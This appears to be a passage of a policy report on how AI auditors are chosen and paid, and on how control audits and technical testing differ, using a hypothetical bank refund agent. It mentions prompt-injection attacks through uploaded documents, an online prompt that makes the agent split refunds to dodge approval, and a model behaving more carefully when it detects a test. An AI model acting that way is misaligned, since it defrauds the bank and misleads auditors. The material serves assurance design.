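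The comparison is stronger for using audits of the same factory, but it is not an experiment, because brands nearly always decided who would pay, and something about those decisions might also have affected the results. Short and colleagues also had no repeat checks, so they could count only the violations that auditors recorded. Skill also mattered in their data. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with another 0.14 recorded violations, so four courses would offset most of the difference associated with who paid.

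Duflo and colleagues cite similar research on credit ratings, comparing an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by the company plausibly had more business at stake.

Some evidence points the other way. *Outsider Oversight* mentions research which found that experts reporting on takeover targets did not produce worse reports when they had the chance to sell the targets other services. In Gujarat itself, there were signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Auditors can therefore benefit from a reputation for honesty, at least when some clients want an honest report.

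Auditing company accounts ought to be the closest comparison to AI assurance, because the same big firms now want to examine AI. But inspections by the American audit regulator and Britain's Financial Reporting Council can't show how much poor auditing results from companies paying their auditors. Nearly every company pays its own auditor, so there is no comparison group, and auditors can miss errors through haste or ignorance. Inspectors also tend to pick riskier audits, so the failure rates they find are a poor guide to audits in general.

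Inspection seems to improve auditors' work. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study that compared auditors whom the American supervisor could inspect with auditors, mostly of foreign companies, whom it could not. Clients paid both groups, but the auditors open to inspection did better work. This supports a moderate version of the profession's argument, that auditors paid by their clients can still do decent work if someone competent checks them.

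### Low bids and lenient auditors

In Gujarat, a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but some plants bought a report for as little as 10,000. At that price, the auditor can't have taken all the readings, and an honest firm that charged enough to take them would have lost the work.

Competition between auditors can weaken an AI audit even when they all report honestly on what they did. Suppose a developer asks three firms to check whether it follows its rule on internet access for models under test. The first proposes to check every connection over six months for $3 million. The second would check a sample of approvals for $1 million, and the third would interview staff and review monthly totals for $300,000. The developer could describe any of them as its independent auditor, but choosing the third would greatly reduce the chance of an embarrassing finding.

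A developer can also choose the auditor whose judgement suits it. Before signing a contract, it could ask each firm whether a late approval would count as a failure, then hire the one with the most lenient answer. The public would see only which firm it hired. Requiring developers to disclose which firms they approached or dismissed, and why, would at least make this easier to spot.

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits, in a market that competes heavily on speed. An anonymous article published in March, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleged that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and relied on firms that rubber-stamped the reports. WeMoral presents the allegations as fact in the title of its article, *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, and says that 493 of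 494 leaked reports were nearly identical.

Delve denies the allegations. It says that it has never signed an audit report and that independent auditors review the evidence (Infinity Compliance, 2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Reports on small software companies with similar controls may share most of their wording, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that nobody did the tests.

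Inc. names three customers, including the software company Lovable, that soon said they were moving to rivals. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Delve left the start-up programme Y Combinator, and WeMoral says that a class action followed. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations, and customers and investors may leave a company just to protect their own reputations.

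If the allegations are true, payment can also distort an audit when an auditor gets a steady stream of clients from one platform, because the auditor has to please the platform, which has promised those clients a fast result. Licences and peer review would also have failed to stop the practice before an anonymous writer exposed it. If Delve is right, the case is little evidence about the effect of payment. Either way, the buyer of a quick report takes a risk. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the allegations but blamed a wider habit of treating SOC 2 as "a checkbox exercise".

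### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Auditors of frontier AI seem unlikely to fabricate results on the scale seen in Gujarat, because the market looks very different. Six companies signed the White House accord, and each is rich enough to pay for a thorough audit. A developer's whole business could suffer if its auditor turned out to have invented results, and journalists and rivals will read any public report closely.

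A more subtle bias seems quite likely. The factory audits are probably the better guide, because an established company carried them out and the results still varied with who paid. The 8% difference is an average over mostly routine violations, so a similar bias could do more harm in an AI audit. The auditor might have only one finding that matters, such as a way for a model to get out of its test environment, and could leave it out or understate it.

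Having few potential clients can strengthen or weaken an auditor's independence. Duflo and colleagues note that concentrated markets can give auditors better reasons to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history suggests this is not enough without oversight. A specialist with only three possible clients is under strong pressure to keep each of them. Brundage and colleagues warn that testers' need for continued access to models adds to this pressure.

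Repeat checks would also be harder for AI systems. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney about ten days later. A second AI tester would need the same version of the model, the same tools and the same access. The developer could keep a frozen copy of the model, so a measurement such as a refusal rate could be checked again. Repeat checks work less well for judgements, such as whether a monitoring system is good enough, because two careful experts may disagree. A bonus for matching the second expert would then reward auditors for guessing what others will say.

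The evidence gives good reason to expect some auditor bias in the developer's favour, but no reliable estimate of how much. It also suggests that money is only part of the problem, and that a remedy should deal with who chooses the auditor and who checks the work.

### Other ways to choose and pay AI auditors

| Remedy | Accountancy firms | Certification bodies | Consultancies | Technical testers |
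|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random or public assignment | Stops developers from choosing a lenient firm, but alliances would rule some firms out | Fairly easy to run, because accreditation already supplies a list | Many would have to drop out over conflicts | Might leave one or two candidates for each risk |
| Pooled levy | Removes the developer's fee, but not income from other services | Removes the fee, but not income from other certificates | Leaves advisory income that may be much larger | Gives them steady income without donors |
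| Payment by insurers or customers | Lets those who rely on the report set its scope | Hard to arrange when one certificate serves thousands of customers | Turns the consultancy into the buyer's adviser | Funds tests of insurable losses, perhaps not of catastrophes |
| Fixed fee | Prevents low bids if there is also a minimum amount of work | Adds to existing rules on audit time | Hard to set for open-ended work | Makes no difference to those who take no fee |
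| Rotation | Brings in fresh eyes but loses knowledge of the client | Costs less, because the audits are more standard | Does little while the firm sells other services | Could remove the only team that understands the models |
| Waiting periods | Limit moves between advice and assurance | Already normal after advice from a related firm | Cannot start until an alliance ends | Shrink a small pool of experts |
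| Refusal of payment | Unrealistic for a business | Unrealistic for a business | Unrealistic for a business | Possible with donors, but the need for access remains |

Assigning auditors to developers comes closest to what Gujarat did. A public body could keep a list of qualified auditors, remove those with ties to the developer and pick one of the rest at random. If four of the eight firms on a list had conflicts, a random draw among the other four would still be worthwhile. For tests of biological risk, only one laboratory might be eligible, and the public body would then simply appoint it. That would still help, because the laboratory would no longer owe its job to the developer. The developer should be able to object to an auditor on security grounds, but an unlimited right to object would let it choose its own auditor again.

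An auditor needs months to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where learning about a client is costly. If the developer could neither end nor renew an auditor's four-year term, the auditor would not need to please the developer to avoid dismissal or win reappointment.

A levy would cover the cost of this without any developer paying its own auditor directly. If auditing each of six developers cost $20 million a year, the fund would need $120 million a year, which the companies could contribute in proportion to their revenue. Who runs the fund matters as much as who pays into it, because developers who controlled it together could favour lenient auditors. The Gujarat experiment didn't test whether an industry would try to influence a levy, because its central pool was money the researchers had raised for the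 study.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. They consider the evidence too thin to recommend any payment model yet. But if a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. The insurer may also want to sell the policy, and a frightening report could drive the customer away.

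Customers want a reliable audit but find it hard to act together. A bank that wants to rely on a $2 million report would rather another bank paid for it. A trade association or a large public buyer could organise 1,000 business customers to split the cost, so that each paid $2,000. Customers would probably pay first for tests of accuracy, privacy and reliability, and leave somebody else to pay for tests of dangers to the general public.

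Fixing the fee only stops low bids if the rules also specify the work required. Otherwise, an auditor can accept the full fee and do only $300,000 worth of work. The timing of payment can also matter. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required companies to pay upfront. An AI developer could likewise pay before it sees any results, though the auditor might still hope for next year's contract.

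The evidence for rotating auditors is mixed. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study that found few benefits from changing the lead partner on financial audits, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change. New auditors may see things their predecessors stopped noticing. But Gujarat limited audit firms to three years at a plant and still got false reports, because a plant that had to replace one lenient auditor could hire another. A frontier developer with only a few auditors to choose from could do the same, so rotation works best when someone other than the company being audited picks the new auditor.

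Waiting periods address conflicts of interest from future jobs and advisory contracts more than those from fees. If an evaluator can't join the developer for a year after an assessment, the prospect of a job there has less influence on the report. The evaluator's employer also has to be able to afford the restriction. A large firm can move a partner to other clients, but a 15-person laboratory might lose a hard-to-replace specialist who doesn't want to wait, unless it pays that person more to stay.

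METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, but a tester that does this still needs the developer's permission to see its next model. The developer can also still choose which tester to invite, so Duflo and colleagues' reasoning about central payment applies here too. A company that doesn't pay its auditor can still shop for a favourable one. A tester's donors may also have strong views about AI, so the tester should disclose who they are.

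## What checking controls shows about how an AI system behaves

An auditor whom the developer neither chose nor paid would still have to decide what evidence to collect. Accountancy firms and certification bodies mostly check controls, while technical testers mostly observe what the system does. Each group has good reasons to doubt that the other's evidence is enough.

Auditors of controls argue that a developer that tests every update, limits what its agents can do and follows up complaints will probably sell well-behaved agents, and will probably keep doing so after the auditor leaves. They add that a test result covers only the version tested. Testers reply that a company can follow all its procedures and still sell an agent that misbehaves, because nobody can yet reliably train a model to do exactly what they want. Sensiba, an accountancy firm that sells both kinds of work, accepts that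 an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not rule this out.

### Two ways to examine a refund agent

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to chat with its customers. A developer built the agent on a frontier company's model and runs the whole service, including the staff who supervise the agent. The agent can refund up to $200 on its own. For a larger refund, it must send a request to a member of staff, and the payment system holds the money until that person approves. The agent has a million conversations a month, and the bank wants to know whether customers could get large refunds they have no right to.

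An auditor of controls would start with the design by reading the rule, asking how the payment system enforces it, and trying to push a $500 refund through a copy of the system without approval. The auditor would then get a list of all refunds above $200 from January to June. The list should come from the payment records, because the approval tool would have no trace of a refund that bypassed it. The auditor would pick 25 or 60 refunds at random and check that someone with the authority to approve each one did so before the money went out. The auditor would also find out who can change the $200 limit and whether anyone has done so.

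These checks could all pass even if the agent were giving money away. Suppose a customer with no valid claim demands $600, and the agent pays it as four refunds of $150. None of the four needs approval, so none appears in the auditor's list, and the control has worked as designed. An auditor who thought hard about the design might have asked about split refunds, but the sampled approvals would not have prompted the question.

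An approval can also be genuine but provide no real check. An employee who handles 400 requests in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, and may see only a summary that the agent wrote. If a customer has fooled the agent with a forged receipt, the summary will include the false claim, the employee will probably approve the request, and the auditor would find a valid approval on file.

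A technical tester would play the customers. In some conversations it would ask politely for money it wasn't owed. In others it would forge receipts, pretend to be a bank manager or hide instructions to the agent in an uploaded document. It might run 3,000 conversations with a copy of the agent and count every one in which the agent, by any route, paid out or requested more than $200 that the customer had no right to. The tester could discover split refunds this way without having thought of them beforehand.

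The tester would miss other things. Perhaps the approval queue grew so long over a holiday weekend in March that an engineer switched off the hold for two days. Testing a copy of the system in May wouldn't reveal this, because the hold would be back on, but the payment records would show it immediately. The tester also can't learn from talking to the agent that the approvers are overworked, or that people who left the company in February can still approve refunds.

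How much a check of controls shows about behaviour depends largely on whether the control limits what can happen or only makes a good result more likely. The hold limits what can happen because it is ordinary software outside the agent, so the agent can't release $500 by itself while the hold is on, however persuasive a customer is. Because conventional software treats the same input the same way each time, accountants often test an automated control like this only once or a few times, then check that nobody has changed it. Reading the payment system's code is a better way to find out whether the agent can make a single large payment without approval than holding thousands of conversations with it.

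By contrast, proof that engineers carried out a required quarterly review of the agent's instructions shows very little about what the agent tells customers. No control like the payment hold backs some important claims, such as that the agent describes the bank's fees accurately, and the only good evidence for them is a large sample of its answers. The accountants' shortcut for automated controls would stop working if the developer replaced the human approver with a second AI model, because that model might reject a request one day and approve an identical one the next.

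Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions that people reach by treating one part of a system as the whole. With the refund agent, an auditor can make this mistake by treating the approval rule as the whole service, and a tester can make it by treating the model that way.

### What a clean sample proves

The auditor and the tester will probably both want to draw a conclusion from a sample with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are random and independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

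| What the provider checks | Number checked, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals for refunds above $200 | 25 | 11.3% |
| Approvals for refunds above $200 | 60 | 4.9% |
| Test conversations with the agent | 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large samples, dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. A single failure raises the bound considerably, to 17.6% for 25 approvals and about 0.16% for 3,000 conversations.

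The bound for the test conversations is low, but at a million conversations a month, a failure rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures. To be 95% confident of fewer than one failure a month on average, the tester would need about 3 million conversations in a row without a failure. The bound for 25 approvals is so high that if the developer paid 4,000 large refunds from January to June, about 450 of them could have lacked approval. Auditors can accept such small samples because they don't rely on the sample alone. This auditor has also read the rule, tried to get past the hold and checked who can change it.

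The two bounds measure different kinds of failure, so comparing them does not show that testing is a hundred times more precise. The 11.3% is a share of the large refunds that the developer paid in those six months, and a failure means that nobody approved the payment. The 0.1% is a share of conversations like the tester's, and a failure means that the agent was willing to give away money. Staff could approve every refund properly while the agent kept requesting undeserved ones, or they could ignore the approval rule while the agent was almost impossible to fool.

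With some strong assumptions, the bank could combine the two results. The tests suggest that the agent requests an undeserved large refund in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, and the sample of 60 suggests that fewer than 4.9% of large refunds skip approval. If undeserved refunds are no more likely than others to skip approval, fewer than 49 per million conversations would lead to an undeserved large refund that skips approval. The bank could be at least 90% confident that both bounds hold, compared with 95% for each alone. But the assumption is weakest when fraudsters exploit gaps in approval. Fraudsters who noticed that the hold was off in March would have rushed in that weekend, and split refunds never reach an approver. The combined figure also leaves out undeserved refunds that staff approved.

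The 3,000 conversations may not be independent either. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and use software to produce many variations of each. If there were 30 scenarios, and the agent always passed or always failed every variation of a given scenario, the test would amount to 30 trials and the upper bound would be 9.5%. The tester may also miss some failures. A tester with thousands of conversations to mark will probably use another AI model, and if that model misses a fifth of the failures, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%, or 1,250 failures a month.

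Tests designed to attack a system can't show how often it will fail in use, because testers choose attacks for their difficulty, not at random. KPMG (2026) announced in August that aIQ Capture, an AI agent platform it had developed, had undergone more than 900 technical tests for AIUC-1 certification, covering problems such as made-up answers and hidden malicious instructions. If these had been random trials and the platform had passed all 900, its failure rate would probably be below 0.33%. Because the tests were not random, ordinary users may see far fewer failures than that, and a patient criminal who tries something new may see many more.

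### How long a conclusion stays valid

A correct conclusion about a past period, such as that staff approved every large refund from January to June, stays true. But the bank mainly wants to know what will happen next, and the evidence supports a forecast only while the conditions it was collected under stay roughly the same.

Customers can change those conditions without doing anything wrong. If the bank opens the chat to small businesses, the agent will start receiving large, complicated claims unlike any in the tests. Attackers change the conditions deliberately. Suppose someone posts a message online that persuades the agent to split refunds in 30% of attempts, and 10,000 of the next month's million conversations use it. The bank would have about 3,000 failures, three times as many as the tests seemed to allow, even though the agent itself would be no worse than before.

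The developer may also change the instructions, the refund limit or the tools the agent can use. The frontier company may replace the underlying model, and then the test results describe an agent that no longer exists. Good processes are most valuable when the agent changes in these ways. If the developer runs a demanding set of tests before each update and blocks any update that fails, the bank has some reason to trust a version that no outsider has seen. But this depends on how good the developer's tests are, which an auditor of controls may be unable to judge.

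The result may have been misleading even on the day of the test. If all the invented customers opened their accounts on the same morning, a capable model might detect that they aren't real and behave more carefully. More conversations of the same kind would not fix this, because they would only measure more precisely how the agent behaves when it detects a test. Comparing the results with records of real conversations would help more.

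Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For the refund agent, the report could specify the model version, the agent's instructions, the $200 limit, the payment tools and the types of customer. If the developer replaced the model on 3 August, the conclusion about the agent's behaviour would lapse that day, but the conclusion about the payment hold might remain valid.

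They would also check some things more often than others. Auditors would periodically review in depth the things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest. At the bank, a yearly audit could cover the approvers' training and workload, and a new model would mean a new round of test conversations. Every night, a program could match all large refunds to approvals and add up the small refunds paid to each customer, which would catch split refunds as well as missing approvals. Because the program would check every payment, there would be no sampling error. Somebody would still have to check controls by confirming that the program worked and that staff acted on its warnings.

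Retesting at fixed intervals covers only some versions of an agent. If the developer updates the agent every six weeks and an outsider tests it every 13, starting on the day of an update, customers will use versions that no outsider has tested for seven of the first 13 weeks. Extra tests after major updates would close most of this gap, but someone independent of the developer should decide which updates are major.

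### The four AI Assurance Levels

A bank that receives an audit report needs to know how much of it relies on the developer's own claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this for audits of frontier developers. Accountants' reasonable and limited assurance differ mainly in how much evidence the provider collects, while the AALs differ more in where the evidence comes from and how much of the company the auditor examines.

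| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access needed | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides; the conclusion is mainly about a particular system | Some non-public information | The peak of existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states | More non-public information, covering risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
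| AAL-3 | Few assumptions | Enough to assess all the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could conceal a significant deception | Enough to rule out such a deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access could include a model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much access they get depends on the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. Companies will worry about leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI tool could also summarise material too secret for the auditors to see directly.

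The refund agent shows what the levels mean, although it isn't a frontier model. At AAL-1, the tester might receive a copy of the agent and trust the developer that it matches the live version. At AAL-2, the tester would do more of its own checks that the two match, draw the payment records directly and interview the approvers. At AAL-4, it would have to rule out the possibility that the developer had altered the records or kept a well-behaved copy of the agent for testers. Running 3 million test conversations instead of 3,000 would not raise the level, because the tester would still be trusting the developer to provide the right copy.

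The bank could detect some deceptions by checking its own record of the money it paid out. Outsiders usually have no independent record of how a frontier developer uses its models internally, which partly explains why the highest level is so difficult. Brundage and colleagues recommend research to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 practical, along with early trials at the leading companies. Some access has improved since January. METR's six people at Anthropic have nearly the same access as the company's own risk team, which seems closer to AAL-2 than testing a finished model from outside.

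The levels would help most if auditors applied them consistently. But auditors could easily disagree about what counts as "less reliance on companies' statements", and a developer would prefer an auditor that awarded AAL-2 for what another would call AAL-1.

### Who does what in the AICPA–AIUC offering

In the US, accountants have started to offer both kinds of evidence together. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering that, according to Desai, pairs SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. It includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Bramwell reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. For now, the AI-specific part comes mostly from AIUC-1, because the criteria that would add AI to SOC 2 are still a draft.

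AIUC, a start-up, launched the AIUC-1 certification in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser describes its more than 50 controls, which cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent, so somebody has to try to fool the refund agent before the developer gets a certificate. For the bank, this is a major advantage over ISO/IEC 42001.

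Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) sets out four steps to certification, which together take most companies four to eight weeks. AIUC's team first looks for gaps in the client's policies, documents and safeguards, then works with the client to fix them. Next, it tests the agent against realistic attacks. Finally, an auditor evaluates the evidence against the standard. Schellman (2026), the first firm approved to do these audits, said in February that it collects the audit evidence and writes the report, while AIUC does the technical evaluations and issues the certificate.

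| Part of the work | Who performs it | Who signs or issues the result |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 examination of controls | A CPA firm that the developer hires | The CPA firm signs an opinion |
| Review of gaps and help with fixing them | AIUC | Nobody; this is advice |
| Attack tests before certification and every quarter | AIUC | AIUC |
| Audit against AIUC-1 | An auditor that AIUC has approved | The auditor writes a report |
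| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC, using the tests and the audit | AIUC issues it |

The AICPA writes standards but does not examine the agent or sign anything about it. One firm could do both the SOC 2 examination and the AIUC-1 audit if it had the necessary licence and AIUC's approval. Schellman could do both, and so could Sensiba, which announced its full accreditation as an AIUC-1 assessor in November (Sensiba, 2026). BSI also audits for AIUC-1, but it is a certification body, so the developer would need a CPA firm for the SOC 2 report.

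Auditors also differ in how they describe the AIUC-1 audit. Sensiba says that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes its part as an audit of operational controls, covering governance, policies and processes. Both descriptions may be accurate if someone else examines the code for BSI's clients. The bank should ask who examined it, because an auditor could see from the code whether the payment system really holds large refunds.

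Companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of providers can now add an AIUC-1 mark to their entry. Buyers may see only the mark and not know which agent it covers. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer decides what counts as one, which agents to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. The refund agent's developer could certify an agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that handles money. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to identify the exact agent, tools and model versions that the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

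### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, helps clients prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step.

Writing the standard is the least worrying, provided outsiders can read it and object. Sensiba reports that AIUC developed the standard with MITRE (an American research organisation), the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory, and updates it every quarter. Frequent updates suit a technology that changes this fast, but a bank comparing two certificates would need to know which edition each developer met.

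AIUC's role in approving auditors matters more. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can get accreditation from a public authority that sells no certificates, but AIUC-1 auditors get theirs from AIUC. AIUC does check their work; for example, Sensiba's accreditation was provisional until AIUC's process included a witness audit, in which an assessor watches the auditor at work. But auditors who found AIUC's own attack tests too easy would have to criticise the organisation that can withdraw their approval. An outside accreditation authority that checked both the tests and the auditors would remove much of this difficulty.

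AIUC's help with fixes creates a self-review threat. For example, its staff might discover split refunds and tell the developer to add an instruction against them. The agent could then pass AIUC's tests for split refunds and receive AIUC's certificate. But if those staff did not think of goodwill vouchers, which the agent can also issue without approval, neither their advice nor their tests would cover them. The rules for accredited 42001 certifiers prohibit this kind of help. Schellman says that it acts only as an independent assessor, but AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. Schellman's February announcement also listed "certification guidance" among its own tasks, though this may only mean explaining the process.

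Zeltser reports that AIUC's founders reject the charge that the company profits from lenient certificates, arguing that AIUC, as the insurer, would bear the losses on certified agents. Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is useful but a little harsh, because an insurer that pays claims has more reason to be careful than a rating agency, which didn't have to compensate investors whenever a highly rated bond failed.

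The strength of that incentive depends on the sums. Suppose AIUC would make $90,000 a year from a developer, in certification fees and premiums after ordinary claims and costs, and its tests reveal a weakness that could lead to a $5 million claim. Based on that year's money alone, AIUC would refuse the certificate only if the weakness added more than 1.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of such a claim. As an insurer, it might also reasonably issue the certificate and charge a higher premium. But the bank would see the same certificate whatever AIUC charged, and wouldn't see the premium, which would be more informative. The incentive disappears if the developer gets certified without buying the insurance, and it weakens if AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers.

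AIUC also has ties to a frontier developer. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a security vendor's blog post, reports that Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, invested in AIUC's $15 million seed round, and that AIUC's founders include people from Anthropic and METR. A personal investment by one founder is much less serious than ownership by Anthropic, but it would still be worth disclosing to a bank choosing between an agent built on Claude and one built on a rival's model.

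The bank would probably still learn more from a few thousand competent attacks on the refund agent than from another policy review, even if the organisation behind the attacks had a financial interest in the result. It would have most reason to trust specific results, such as the number and kind of attacks AIUC tried and the version it tested, and less reason to trust the pass or fail decision. It should be particularly careful with the safety and society parts of AIUC-1, where, according to Zeltser, documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

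### Responsibility for a joint conclusion

Desai argues that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither kind of expertise automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. This is a good case for joint engagements, although collecting two experts' separate reports does not produce a joint conclusion.

Under the AICPA–AIUC offering, the bank would apparently receive a SOC 2 opinion from a CPA firm and a certificate from AIUC. Suppose the CPA firm finds that the developer's security controls worked from January to June, and AIUC certifies the agent in April. The bank asked whether customers can get large refunds they have no right to, which depends on the agent, the payment hold and the approvers together. Unless someone has agreed to answer that question, the CPA firm can correctly say that it reported only on controls, and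 AIUC that it tested only the agent.

The parties could settle this in several ways. The CPA firm could sign a single conclusion and use AIUC's testers as outside experts. It would then be solely responsible for the conclusion, and would have difficulty showing that the testers were objective because AIUC also advises and insures the same developer. A technical tester could instead lead and hire accountants to sample the approvals, which might suit a claim that is mostly about the model. The tester would need a way to judge the accountants' work and enough insurance to cover its liability for the result. Both firms could also sign and accept responsibility for the whole, but few would want to be liable for work they can't check.

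Separate reports are the easiest choice and can be enough if the contract deals with the gaps. The contract should name the claim the bank cares about and state who, if anyone, will draw a conclusion on it. The two providers should examine the same version of the agent, and the tests should fall within the period the accountants cover. Each provider should be free to read the other's evidence, because each one's findings affect the other's. If the April tests reveal split refunds, the accountants have to reconsider whether the approval rule was well designed, even if every approval in their sample was valid.

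The contract also has to cover disagreements between the tester and the accountant. If two of 3,000 attacks on the agent succeed, the tester may see an excellent result, while the accountant may see a breach of a rule that allows no exceptions. They should agree on a threshold before testing begins and name someone not employed by the developer to decide borderline cases. Independence rules should apply to both providers, because an independent accountant's signature doesn't remove the tester's conflict of interest.

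If the agent passes its quarterly retest in April and fails in July, the certificate could remain on the developer's website, and the SOC 2 report would still be correct because it covers a period that ended in June. Someone must be required to tell the bank about the failure within a fixed number of days and have the power to suspend the certificate. AIUC is the obvious choice because it runs the retests and issues the certificate. It should tell the CPA firm at the same time, particularly if the firm has not yet signed its opinion. The bank's contract with the developer should specify whether the agent may keep paying refunds in the meantime.

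## What legally required audits of algorithms have shown

Two laws make companies hire outside auditors for their algorithms. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, including the systems that decide what each user sees. Under both laws, companies choose and pay their own auditors. In New York, few employers publish an audit. The EU's platform auditors publish hundreds of pages but often decline to answer the hardest questions.

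### New York City's hiring law

Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer whose recruiters give the tool's score the same weight as an interview can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply, without telling anyone.

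According to the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which reproduces the law with its regulations, an independent auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit. The regulations exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

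They don't require a licence, an exam, insurance or any review of the auditor's work. They also don't expressly bar an auditor from selling the employer other services, so a consultancy that earns ten times as much from advising an employer on pay as from auditing its tool could apparently still qualify. Specialist consultancies such as ORCAA and DCI Consulting do much of the auditing. A vendor can commission one audit of its tool and share it with customers, although each employer remains responsible for having a valid audit.

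### What a bias audit must calculate

The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool selects candidates, the impact ratio is the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group.

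Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and the employer interviews the 50 candidates with the highest scores.

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, which the audit must use | 280 of 500 (56%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 0.79 |
| Score needed for an interview | 40 of 500 (8%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 0.25 |

The employer would publish the 0.79, just below the four-fifths rule of thumb. It could keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio (other laws against discrimination still apply). Nobody would have to calculate the 0.25, although it describes much better what happened to women who wanted an interview.

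Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one employer, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5. If it selects half of 900 men and half of 900 women at the other employers, the pooled ratio is 0.95. The first employer could publish that figure as long as its own data went into the pool.

An advantage of the ratio over most criteria for AI is that two competent auditors with the same data should get the same answer. But it does not cover age or disability.

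### Few published audits

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early check of compliance with the law, in which 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). These counts don't show how many of the other employers broke the law, because some may have used no automated tool and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is hiding something.

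Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. That might mean hiring tools are mostly fair, but employers also had good reason to keep bad results private. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a published audit showing bias could attract a discrimination lawsuit, so a lawyer might advise that ignoring the law is less risky than complying. The fines make that advice plausible. A first violation costs $500 and each later one costs $500 to $1,500, with each day of use counted as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days would therefore owe at most $44,000 for the missing audit, which is probably less than the cost of defending a lawsuit.

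At least 116 audits were public by early November 2024. That is more than one might expect from the students' sample, but still few for a city with so many large employers.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to establish an effective auditing regime. Its definitions were unclear, so auditors, vendors and employers had largely settled among themselves what it meant in practice. Auditors struggled to get the data they needed, and people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but they help explain the students' results, since both studies found that the law left too many decisions to the companies it was meant to check.

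### The state's review of enforcement

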